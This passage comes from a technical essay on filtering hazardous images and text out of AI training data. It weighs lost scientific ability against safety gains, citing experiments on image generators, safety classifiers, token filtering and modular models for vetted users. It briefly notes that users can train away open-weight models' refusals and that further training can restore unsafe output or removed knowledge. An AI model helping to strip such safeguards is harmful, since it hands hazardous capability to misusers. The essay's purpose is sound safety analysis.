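They differ more in which models they have in mind. Anthropic runs its models on its own computers and can check every request. Users can run an open-weight model without those checks and train away its refusals. O'Brien therefore argued that filtering is worth more for open-weight models, at least until developers find other safeguards that users cannot remove. Fortune reported that OpenAI reused its CBRN filters for an open-weight model, which suggests a similar view. For models that a company runs itself, O'Brien suggested giving most users a filtered version and registered scientists a separate one.

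O'Brien conceded that simple filters would struggle to remove dangerous knowledge precisely. Wei's conclusion was about chemical and biological weapons, and Wei explicitly allowed that filtering might be worthwhile for subjects with few legitimate uses. Wei's case is therefore strongest for a company that can monitor its users and wants its models to do science. It is much weaker for open-weight models, where the checks Anthropic prefers are not available.

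### From text to pictures

Image filters, like text filters, probably remove a larger share of harmless scientific material than of other material. EleutherAI's keyword list flagged about 8% of web documents but about half of the harmless documents in a test set that was mostly biology. The hypothetical image filter in the previous section removed 0.4% of all pictures and 30% of the scientific ones. The text result makes that 30% look less extreme, although a good image classifier could separate harmful from harmless material better than a list of words does.

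A rule against all laboratory scenes resembles the broad Wikipedia filter, because it removes whole neighboring subjects to catch a little more of the hazardous material. If the same pattern holds for pictures, most of the damage would come from removing those neighboring subjects.

Anthropic had trouble with AI-written test documents, and tests of image filters could have a similar problem. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on harmless diagrams and guides, but the pictures in that test were AI-generated.

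The size of these losses can't be used to estimate what image filters would lose. EleutherAI studied only text models, and calls for similar experiments with models that also handle other kinds of data. Web text is so repetitive that if a filter removes one explanation of how vaccines work, thousands of others remain, which may be why the filtered models still did well in ordinary biology. Pictures of a specialized instrument or type of scan may be too scarce for the remaining ones to make up for those a filter removes.

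Text filters also have more evidence to use than image filters. A document about Crohn's disease contains hundreds of words that a careful classifier could use to recognize it as harmless. A photograph of a flask may offer almost no such evidence, especially to a filter that ignores the caption. But a model trained without the photograph may still learn the chemistry from text, so its scores on written questions could stay high even if it could not recognize the apparatus.

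## What does a model lose when scientific pictures are removed?

How much a model loses probably depends on how many pictures of a subject remain in the training data after filtering. Researchers have not tested this by removing scientific pictures, but they have compared how well models handle common and rare subjects. One group has trained an image generator on data with and without unsafe pictures.

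### How accuracy depends on the number of pictures

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this question, though the models it covers are now old. It examined "zero-shot" performance, meaning performance on a task for which a model had no specially prepared training examples. For example, CLIP can name bird species without training on a labeled set of birds. But its web data may have included thousands of captioned pictures of each species, so the birds may not have been new to it.

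The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, including objects, scenes and activities. They counted how often each concept appeared in five training sets of between 3 million and 400 million image-text pairs. They included a pair only if the caption contained the word for the concept and a tagging model found the concept in the picture. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

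Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of pictures increased tenfold. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds some number of points, adding that many again takes 9,000 more pictures, and the next equal gain takes another 90,000. The pattern held for recognizing objects, matching pictures with captions and the quality of generated pictures.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests from a set of 200 million and used models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the models still did better on common concepts than on rare ones. The pattern also appeared in models trained on 30 million AI-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts.

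More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training sets. A new test, "Let It Wag!", covers 290 of the rarest, such as the wormsnake and the ocarina. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap narrowed among the most capable ones.

Later work extended the finding to combinations of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) applied the same method to pictures of familiar objects in new combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used synthetic pictures of paired concepts. CLIP's accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with how much more often the two concepts had appeared together in training than chance would predict, with an accuracy gap of 18%.

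If a filter removed laboratory pictures, a model would still learn to recognize gloves, thermometers and glass jars, because they also appear in pictures of kitchens. But it could have few examples of these objects arranged on a laboratory bench.

Rarity may do less harm than these results suggest. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that CLIP handles rare concepts better than models trained on a fixed list of labels, and that the harm shrinks as datasets grow. Today's largest training sets are much bigger than those in these studies.

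The 2024 result also comes from comparing different concepts. Rare ones may be harder to recognize for other reasons, such as a close resemblance between species, so removing pictures of a single concept might have a smaller effect than the result suggests. The recognition tests covered birds, cars, food, aircraft and satellite images, but no medical scans and hardly any laboratory equipment.

### What removing 30% or 90% would cost

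Suppose the pattern does hold when a filter removes pictures of one concept. With *n* pictures, accuracy is *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*, where *b* is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase. If a filter removes a share *r* of the pictures, accuracy changes by:

*b* log₁₀(1 − *r*)

The loss depends only on the fraction of pictures removed, so going from 10,000 to 7,000 lowers performance as much as going from 100 to 70. The last column of the table uses an invented value of 10 points for each tenfold change in the number of pictures.

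| Share removed | Left from 10,000 | Tenfold steps lost | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 0.046 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 7,000 | 0.155 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.301 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 2 | 20 |

Losing 30% of the pictures lowers a model's score only about a sixth as much as losing 90%, a tenfold reduction, and many tests would be too noisy to detect the smaller drop. A filter that removes 30% of the pictures in every scientific subject might therefore do little damage, while one that removes nearly all the pictures in a few subjects could do a lot, even if both remove the same total. In the earlier example, where the filter removed 90% of glassware pictures and 23.3% of other scientific pictures, the model would lose 10 points on glassware and about 1.2 on each of the other subjects.

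Losses from successive filters add up. If a hazard filter keeps 70% of a subject's pictures and a CLIP filter then keeps 15% of those, only 10.5% remain. That is a loss of 0.98 steps, where each step is a tenfold reduction. The hazard filter accounts for only 0.155 steps, so a developer who noticed the shortage would be wrong to blame it for most of the loss.

The formula stops working when almost no pictures are left, because accuracy can't fall below the level of guessing and the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also assumes that the remaining pictures are as varied as the original ones, which is unlikely after filtering. A classifier that flags working laboratories would remove pictures of crowded benches and keep product photographs of a clean flask on a white background. A model trained on what remains might recognize the flask in a catalog but not in use, so the true loss could be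 larger than the table shows.

### An image generator trained without unsafe pictures

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, come closest to testing how a hazard filter affects an image model. They ran a classifier called LlavaGuard on 7.94 million AI-generated pictures, and it labeled 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. They then trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on seven versions of the data, with the same settings and number of training steps each time.

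To measure safety, they gave each model 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were attempts to obtain unsafe pictures, and had LlavaGuard judge the results.

| Training set | Unsafe share of training pictures | Number of unsafe pictures | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| All unsafe pictures removed | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| Copies of unsafe pictures added, 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
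| More copies added, 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| Random sample, 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| Random sample, 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million, with all the original unsafe pictures | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Filtering lowered the unsafe share of the output by about four percentage points. The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 7.94 million pictures and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, all seven models produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time.

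The model trained without any pictures labeled unsafe still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts. Friedrich and colleagues therefore tried a stricter rule and discarded every picture that any of four classifiers flagged. This removed 14.7% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had passed, or about 1.2 million, but lowered the rate of unsafe output only to 13.6%.

The three additional classifiers rarely agreed about those extra pictures. Two or more of them flagged only 1.0% of the pool, so about 93% of the newly discarded pictures had a single flag. Some of these may have been unsafe, but the step removed twelve times as many pictures as the first filter and brought a smaller benefit.

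The results also suggest that weapons pictures are a poor target for this kind of filter. Unsafe training data raised unsafe output by 4.1 points. The category that combined weapons and substance abuse made up 37.5% of the unsafe training pictures but accounted for only 0.8 of those points, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8. However, these were general pictures of weapons and drugs, and the experiment did not test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

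### Why everyday captions cannot reveal a scientific loss

Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality from filtering. They generated 30,000 pictures with each model from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and scored them on three standard measures. FID compares the generated pictures as a group with real photographs, and a lower score is better. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its caption, and ImageReward predicts which pictures people would prefer.

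| | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 27.9 | 0.260 | −1.191 |
| All unsafe pictures removed | 28.1 | 0.261 | −1.226 |
| Random sample of 100,000 | 26.5 | 0.256 | −1.209 |

The first two rows are almost identical, which is good evidence that removing 1.2% of the pictures did not harm the model's ability to draw a kitchen or a street. The rows provide little evidence about its ability to draw centrifuges or tissue slides, because COCO captions rarely mention them.

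An average score could easily hide the damage. Suppose 1% of the captions described laboratories, and the CLIPScore on those captions fell from 0.26 to 0.15 because the model could no longer draw laboratories. The overall score would drop by only 0.0011, which is less than the ordinary differences among the seven models.

The model in the last row trained on about 99% fewer different pictures than the original, yet it had a slightly better FID and nearly the same scores on the other measures. If these scores barely change when 99% of a dataset is removed, they can't be expected to show the loss of a few scientific subjects. A separate measure on the safety prompts did detect reduced variety at that size, as the distance it measures roughly doubled.

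AI-generated collections probably contain few accurate micrographs, spectra or photographs of real instruments, so the filter had little scientific imagery to remove.

### How well models read scientific pictures

Tests with real scientific pictures would be more informative. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) used an early example, MaCBench, to test four leading models of the time. The models recognized laboratory equipment with 77% average accuracy, but scored 46% on questions about laboratory situations, such as which of two similar setups was more dangerous. They scored 24% on atomic force microscopy images, which map a surface in extremely fine detail.

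Alampara and colleagues also found that the crystal structures the models got right had more Google results than those they got wrong, even when the task was only to count the kinds of atom in a picture. They used the number of results as a rough guide to how often a structure appeared in training data. This fits the 2024 findings on concept frequency, but Google results count web pages, not training pictures, so the models could have learned about the common structures from text.

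Newer models still score low on such tasks. On *OmniMatBench* (2026), which covers 19 areas of materials science, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score at 0.372 out of 1, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.347 and GPT-5.5 at 0.324.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most realistic test of laboratory assistance. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience wrote its 756 questions based on real laboratory records, including photographs, instrument screens, spectra and microscope images. A model has to judge the state of an experiment, explain what probably went wrong or choose the next step. Two AI models graded the answers from 0 to 3 using instructions written by experts. Human graders checked a sample of one tested model's answers and gave similar average scores.

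Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. On 100 of the questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five participants with PhDs averaged 45.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% on the same questions and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. Since the best models came close to the PhD group, the low scores partly reflect how hard the questions are. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

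Li and colleagues also replaced the pictures in those 100 questions with pictures from other questions of the same type. The eight models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The answers clearly depend on the pictures, so a model that became worse at reading them would probably give worse advice. But a mismatched picture can mislead a model, which is different from the model being unable to interpret a picture.

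A useful test of filtering would separate a model's ability to read pictures from its knowledge of the science. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible with a set of difficult chemistry problems. Each problem includes a real image and a written description of what a competent reader would see in it. If a filter had damaged only a model's ability to read pictures, the model's scores should fall when it is given the image but stay the same when it is given the description. However, the problems are hard in any form, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 23.2% when it had to solve whole problems in one attempt.

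These benchmarks don't show how a filter affected a model, because the companies don't disclose enough about their training pictures, and poor results could also come from weak reasoning or too few scientific pictures on the web. When a model already scores close to chance, as on DataComp's cancer-slide tests, a filter can't lower its score much further.

### Seeing a hazard and knowing about it

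A model can know the relevant facts about laboratory safety and still fail to apply them to a picture. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) made 1,207 AI-generated pictures of safe and unsafe laboratories, with hazards such as a chemical spill or a worker without eye protection. They asked seven models to decide whether there was a hazard, giving them either the picture or a written list of the objects in it, their condition and how they were arranged.

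Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.62 with the picture alone and 0.94 with the list. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.86 and 0.96. The lists in this comparison did not name any hazardous properties, so the models had to infer the danger. They had evidently learned a good deal about laboratory safety but missed details in the pictures.

This weakens the argument that text can make up for missing pictures. Text about spills teaches a model why a spill is dangerous, but not necessarily what one looks like on a gray bench. But the models also lacked a more general skill, such as noticing where objects are in relation to each other. A model could improve at that by training on ordinary pictures that no hazard filter would remove.

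Models used for safety monitoring also need pictures of dangerous situations, which a hazard filter may be especially likely to remove. When Chakraborty and colleagues tried GPT-5.2 Pro as an automatic checker for their pictures, it treated the presence of a biohazard waste container as a hazard, when the real hazard would be storing the waste improperly. Filtering training data this way would discard pictures of laboratories that follow the rules.

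Other uses depend on different pictures. A model that assists with research needs plots and spectra, which a filter for laboratory scenes would mostly keep. A model that helps read medical scans needs pictures that a violence or nudity filter is more likely to remove. A model used in teaching might have to explain a student's photograph of an experiment or draw the apparatus for a worksheet. Image generators can fail badly at drawing rare objects. For example, the models that Udandarao and colleagues tried could not draw an ocarina correctly.

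### Can developers repair the loss?

The loss is most likely to be small or temporary in fields with large collections of specialist pictures. In an earlier estimate, a billion web pictures contained about 4,500 from histopathology. If a filter removed 90% of them, 450 would remain. A developer could restore the original number by adding 4,050 pictures from a curated collection, or have ten times as many by adding 44,550. Finding that many is realistic, since one collection drawn from biomedical papers already has 24 million image-caption pairs.

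A model may also learn more from curated pictures than from the ones the filter removed, because people who know the subject write the captions for the curated ones. Developers of medical models already add such pictures, whether or not a hazard filter removed any. For histopathology, I expect the choice of specialist data to matter more than the filter.

Photographs of school apparatus, failed experiments and factory equipment are harder to replace, because research papers contain fewer of them than charts and microscope images. Chakraborty and colleagues used AI-generated pictures because staging real laboratory accidents would be dangerous.

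Their experiment comes closest to testing whether later training can repair the loss. They trained three small models on 841 of the generated pictures and tested them on 256 others based on different scenarios.

| F1 score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion parameters | 0.42 | 0.66 |

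Fewer than a thousand pictures produced a large improvement, and accuracy on general questions about pictures changed by no more than three percentage points. But the training also rewarded the models for first listing the objects in a scene and how they were related, and it directed their attention to the relevant parts of the picture.

The improvement carried over only partly to real photographs. On a set with 13 hazards and 8 safe scenes, each model found one hazard before training and between four and seven afterward, which is encouraging, but the set is tiny. The experiment shows that later training can improve a weak skill. It doesn't show that such training can fully restore a skill lost to filtering, because no one had deliberately removed laboratory pictures from these models' original training data.

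A direct test would take a model trained on filtered pictures, add a few hundred or a few thousand specialist pictures back to its training, and compare it with a model trained on unfiltered pictures. The test should include subjects missing from the added pictures. Otherwise, a developer could fix only the gaps the test measured and leave the others.

Later training can also undo some of the filter's effect. Friedrich and colleagues trained their generators further on a small set of attractive pictures that all four classifiers had labeled safe. The unsafe output of the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the extra training made the model more capable and realistic in general, including when producing unsafe images. Developers who repair a filtered model with specialist pictures would need to measure its safety again.

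### When the lost ability is dual-use

Some of the abilities a filter removes may be ones its developer wanted to remove. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model can give practical help with troubleshooting virology experiments. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as part of a set of tests from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. SecureBio describes the test as multimodal, meaning it uses pictures as well as text.

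A model that can look at a failed experiment and suggest what to change could help a laboratory develop a vaccine, but it could also help someone grow a dangerous virus. If a filter removed pictures of virology work and the VCT score fell, a biosecurity team could reasonably count the drop as a success, while a vaccine researcher could reasonably count it as a loss.

Removing pictures may not lower such scores very far. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models compared scored above the human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions that SecureBio had kept private. These included the gpt-oss models, which read only text and for which OpenAI reportedly reused its CBRN text filters. Knowledge from text was apparently enough to do well on many of the questions, even though the test was meant to involve pictures.

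A model can also score low because it refuses questions that it may be able to answer. On two related biology tests, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than other models on the ones they answered. A developer who wants to know which abilities a filter removed should therefore count refusals separately or test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

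Comparing several tests would help show whether a filter had removed more than its developer intended. Suppose a filter lowers a model's VCT score by 10 points and its score on ordinary laboratory questions by 1. Most of the loss is then in the dual-use area. If both scores fall by 10 points, the filter has also damaged general laboratory skills, and the developer can't use the danger of virology to justify that part of the loss. *LabOPBench* would suit the test of ordinary laboratory skills fairly well, since its questions come from organic synthesis and materials science, though a filter for chemical weapons would need a comparison further from chemistry.

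## How can a filter spare legitimate pictures?

If a policy bans every laboratory scene, even a perfect classifier will discard pictures of school flasks. The most direct remedy is to write a narrower policy and use a classifier that can apply it.

### Narrower policies

A vision-language model can take a written policy as input along with a picture, which a classifier that uses only the picture's embedding cannot do. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained several such models to judge pictures against written rules. One of them later sorted the training data in *No Safe Dose*.

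LlavaGuard's standard policy has nine categories, each with a list of what a picture should not contain and a list of what it may contain. The category for weapons and drugs bars illegal weapons shown with intent to promote violence, but allows weapons in a legal and safe setting. The nudity category allows educational content about the human body. The model rates each picture as safe or unsafe, assigns it a category and gives a short explanation. A developer can change the policy by moving a line from one list to the other, or by declaring a whole category acceptable.

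To train the models to apply the policy, Helff and colleagues took pictures that people had rated unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit each picture's category, and changed the label to safe. A model that ignored the policy would get these examples wrong.

On 824 test examples, the larger LlavaGuard model caught 91.4% of the unsafe pictures with 88.0% precision, while GPT-4o caught 56.0%. When a rewritten policy permitted a picture, the LlavaGuard model followed the new rule about 89% of the time. The published scores imply a false positive rate of about 9.7%, which would be far too high for a web dataset, but the test contains many borderline pictures.

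The model flagged a much smaller share of ImageNet. It put about 36,000 of the 1.3 million pictures in the weapons and drugs category but rated only 11,000 of those unsafe. A filter that removed the whole category would also have removed the other 25,000.

Helff and colleagues then trained an image-recognition model on ImageNet with and without the roughly 20,000 pictures that LlavaGuard had rated unsafe in any category. This is the closest published test of how a hazard filter affects a model's ability to recognize particular objects.

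| Accuracy | Trained on all pictures | Trained on filtered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 67.2% ± 0.5 | 67.4% ± 0.4 |
| Ten most heavily filtered categories | 53.6% ± 3.5 | 46.9% ± 4.8 |

Overall accuracy did not change, but accuracy in the ten categories that lost the most pictures fell by 6.7 points. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true drop could be much smaller. The filter removed up to 55% of the pictures in some categories, including assault rifles, army tanks, missiles and syringes. A 55% cut would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points under the formula in the previous section, which uses an invented rate of 10 points for each tenfold change.

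The syringe pictures are the most worrying of these losses. LlavaGuard's policy bars pictures of illegal drug use but allows factual information about legal drugs, so a photograph of a vaccination should pass. The researchers don't report how many of the removed syringe pictures showed medical settings.

Later tests suggest that LlavaGuard follows unfamiliar policies less well. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and had an image editor change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labeled the originals and the edited copies under five policies, from very permissive to very strict. LlavaGuard scored 44.2 out of 100 overall, while a general model with no special safety training scored 48.7. LlavaGuard rejected about half of the pictures under the most permissive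 policy, which allowed all of them.

Two of the five policies were deliberately strange, and one banned pictures of people kissing, so the overall score probably understates how well LlavaGuard would do under a sensible policy. But a sister model made a more ordinary mistake, rejecting a picture of a revolver in a museum display although the policy explicitly allowed museum exhibits. Its explanation was that the picture had no educational content.

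A narrower policy can also let hazardous pictures through. LlavaGuard's rules allow general educational material about how substances are made, so the model has to separate it from material that is too detailed. It might pass a dangerous diagram that looks like a textbook page. LlavaGuard also has no category for CBRN weapons, and Piao and colleagues note that its design lets developers change existing categories but not add new ones. A developer would probably have to train a new version to cover these weapons.

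The amount of computing needed is manageable. The smallest LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per picture on one A100, a common data-center chip. A billion pictures would take about 21,000 chip-hours, or less than a day on 1,000 chips.

### A second look at flagged pictures

A developer can use a classifier that needs little compute for the first pass and have a stronger model recheck only the pictures it flags. The stronger model can also read the caption and the surrounding web page, which might show that a flask is part of a school lesson or that a field gun belongs to a museum.

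In the earlier example of a billion pictures, the first filter flagged about 4 million. Suppose the second model clears 90% of the harmless ones and confirms 95% of the hazardous ones.

| | In the corpus | Flagged by the first filter | Removed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 1,000 | 950 | about 900 |
| Harmless, scientific | 10,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Harmless, ordinary | 989,999,000 | 989,999 | 99,000 |

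The review cuts the share of scientific pictures removed from 30% to 3%, but it also lowers recall from 95% to about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). It saves 2.7 million scientific pictures and lets through about 48 more hazardous ones. Only about one in 440 of the pictures still removed is hazardous.

Qu and colleagues paid $20 per 1,000 pictures for GPT-4V in 2024. At that price, reviewing the flagged pictures would cost about $80,000, and running the same model on the whole corpus would cost $20 million.

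A developer who finds 90% recall too low can make the first filter stricter and rely on the review to restore most of the scientific pictures it wrongly flags. If the first filter caught 99% of the hazards but flagged 60% of the scientific pictures, the final recall would be about 94%, and 6% of the scientific pictures would be lost. Recall would be one point lower than with the original filter and no review, but only one-fifth as many scientific pictures would be lost.

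The assumed 90% and 95% may be too optimistic. Flagged pictures are the ones that most resemble hazards, so a reviewer will find them harder to judge than a random sample. GPT-5.4 caught only 90.8% of the harmful pictures in Zhu and colleagues' test, and that rate would lower the final recall here to about 86%. Anthropic's trouble with Claude as a second check on text is another reason to test the reviewer on real web pictures before relying on it.

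Review works because it discards a picture only when both models flag it. The four-classifier rule in *No Safe Dose* was stricter, discarding a picture if any classifier flagged it. Friedrich and colleagues also compared that rule with LlavaGuard alone, using training sets of about 769,000 pictures each. The stricter rule lowered unsafe output by only 1.5 percentage points, from 15.3% to 13.8%.

They got a larger improvement without removing any pictures, by replacing the part of the generator that reads prompts with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP already trained to unlearn unsafe concepts. Unsafe output fell from 20.6% to 13.0%, even with all the unsafe pictures still in the training data. The strictest filter, with the original prompt reader, reached 13.6%. These figures cover subjects such as nudity and violence, and nobody has shown that the method would work for weapons-related knowledge.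 Still, they suggest that a developer who wants more safety should consider other safeguards before making the filter stricter.

### Exempting trusted sources

Datasets built from web crawls usually record where each picture came from, so a developer could exempt journals, textbook publishers, universities and museums from the hazard filter. This takes almost no computation and would keep many pictures that a classifier has trouble classifying, such as museum weapons and surgical photographs.

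But dual-use material often comes from respectable sources. *Deep Ignorance* took its keyword list from research papers on subjects such as virology, and a blanket exemption for journals would let figures from similar papers into the training data. If half of the scientific pictures in the billion-picture example came from exempt sources, along with a fifth of the hazardous ones, the scientific loss would fall from 30% to 15%. Recall would also fall, from 95% to 76%, which makes the exemption a much worse trade-off than the second review.

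An exemption for journals may save fewer pictures than expected, because a filter for laboratory scenes would mostly keep the journals' charts anyway. The photographs most at risk include those on a chemistry teacher's own web page, which a list of trusted publishers is unlikely to include. A list drawn up by an English-speaking team could also favor well-known Western institutions, as CLIP filtering favored Western websites.

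School textbooks and museum catalogs are better candidates for a full exemption than specialist journals, because their authors write for a general audience. For journals, the developer could show the second reviewer each picture's source. Coming from a surgery journal would then count in a picture's favor without guaranteeing that it stays.

### Removing part of a document or picture

Text filters usually discard a whole document even when only a few sentences are a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi of Anthropic and Stanford and the independent researcher Alec Radford tested filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

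The method has three steps:

1. The researchers labeled individual tokens in a sample of documents as medical or not. They used a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features people can describe, and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, and the label could then spread to neighboring tokens.
2. They trained a small classifier to imitate those labels, because the original tool was too expensive to run on the whole dataset.
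3. They either hid the medical tokens from the model in training or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with hidden tokens was so weak on medical text that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When the filter removed whole documents, an unfiltered model could have matched the result with about 1/30 of the computing. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance.

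Rathi and Radford also varied how strict both filters were, using models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology. On exam questions, the largest models did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other sciences or the humanities.

The document filter did worse because medical text is scattered. It flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so the filter also missed many short passages.

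Finer removal also has drawbacks. When asked how adults get botulism, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A user who didn't know the subject might not notice that a fluent answer came from a model with a gap in its knowledge. Small increases in labeling errors also made the filter much less effective. The researchers caution that a larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a search tool.

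The simplest way to spare a legitimate picture is to change its caption. If an ordinary photograph has a caption that gives hazardous details, a developer can change the caption to "glassware on a laboratory bench" and keep the picture. The model would still learn what the glassware looks like, though perhaps not its specialist name. This doesn't help when the hazardous detail is in the picture itself.

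When only part of a picture is hazardous, such as instructions on a whiteboard behind a student, the developer could blur or cover that part. The closest test of this concerns privacy. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) trained recognition models on ImageNet pictures with blurred faces and tested them on pictures with the same blurring. The share of pictures for which the correct label was among a model's five best guesses fell by 0.1% to 0.7%, averaging 0.4%. Covering the faces with gray reduced accuracy more than blurring them did.

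That loss is small, but faces are incidental to most ImageNet categories. In a technical diagram, the hazardous region may be the main subject, and covering it could leave little worth learning. The study also measured only how well the models recognized objects, not whether they could reconstruct what the blurring hid.

Image editors could replace an unsafe region instead of covering it, as Piao and colleagues did to make their test pictures. This seems risky for training data, because a diagram with one part swapped for something harmless would teach the model false engineering. A model may also be able to recreate unsafe parts that were removed. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that their generators still produced unsafe pictures after filtering because the generators could combine elements of safe ones.

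No one appears to have tested masking on laboratory or weapons pictures. To do so, researchers could train one model on the original pictures, one on the same pictures with the hazardous regions masked, and one without those pictures at all. They could then test each model for ordinary laboratory skills and for the ability the filter was meant to remove.

### Replacing what the filter removes

O'Brien recommends replacing what the filter removes with harmless material from the same field. O'Brien says that in the *Deep Ignorance* work, replacing flagged documents with general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Reweighting the remaining pictures, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 2, also restores a subject's share of the training data, but it gives the model nothing new to learn from.

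Replacement pictures have to match the missing ones closely. In the earlier glassware example, the filter removed 900,000 of 1 million glassware pictures. Adding 900,000 charts from biomedical papers would restore the total number of scientific pictures but still leave only 100,000 pictures of glassware. The developer would need photographs of flasks in use, taken in different rooms and from different angles. Schools, equipment makers and university teaching laboratories could supply some of these, though getting permissions and writing captions would take work.

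The main safety concern is that replacement pictures bring back some of what the filter removed. A developer who collects a million new laboratory photographs has to screen them too, and the original filter would wrongly reject many of them for the same reasons as before. Replacement therefore works best after the developer has improved the policy or added a second review. Harmless pictures can also help a model work out hazardous facts from related knowledge, but any model useful for science will have this problem.

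### Separate models for vetted users

Some pictures have both legitimate and hazardous uses. A developer could train a general model without them, then continue training a copy on the removed pictures and offer it only to registered scientists. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for text. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, and that starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could add the removed material back without training from scratch.

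Training separate models for many combinations of subjects would be expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested removable modules of the kind Anthropic has described, which build on gradient masking. Their main test used 800-million-parameter language models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language.

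Training five separately filtered models would have taken five times the computing of one ordinary training run. The modular model closely matched their performance with the computing of a single run. Its four modules could be turned on or off in 16 combinations, and turning on several at once did not weaken any of them.

The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training data, so that filters treated unlabeled virology papers as ordinary text. An unfiltered model would need 85% of its training to match the filtered model on the subjects it was supposed to lack, but only 60% to match the model that used modules, which means the modules removed more. Tolerating missing labels could be valuable for pictures, which are hard to label accurately, but the experiment used only text.

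The researchers don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. The attack they tested used only about half a million tokens of further training. They expect that someone with much more data could recover part of the missing knowledge, which is also true of filtered models.

A version for vetted users creates a new way for hazardous knowledge to leak. A registered user could share an account or misuse the model, and someone who stole the complete modular model would get its sensitive modules too. The developer can delete those modules before an open-weight release.

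Offering registered scientists a complete version of the model also suits only a narrow set of pictures. Virologists might be willing to apply for access, but a 14-year-old with a question about a distillation experiment will use the general model. If the developer has removed most laboratory photographs from that model's training data, the scientists' version won't help the student.

### An audit a developer could run

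Developers already have the data they need to find out how much legitimate material their filters remove. A useful audit could work as follows:

1. **Sample by field.** Before any filter runs, the developer draws about 1,000 harmless pictures from each of ten or so groups, such as school glassware, industrial equipment, surgery, microscope slides, museum weapons and engineering cutaways. A random sample of the whole corpus would contain too few of these. The developer should find them partly through captions and source websites, because relying on the filter's own model could hide its blind spots.
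2. **Run every filter separately.** The developer records which filters would remove each picture, including the quality filter, to learn which one caused each loss.
3. **Have experts label the removed pictures.** At least three people who know the field judge each one against the written policy, without seeing the classifier's score. They mix in some pictures that the filter kept, so that the reviewers can't assume every picture is suspect. For each removal, they say whether the policy is too broad, the classifier made an error or the picture is dual-use, and the developer reports how often they agreed.
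4. **Publish pass rates with their uncertainty.** The developer reports a separate rate for each group and for each filter, as well as for all the filters together.
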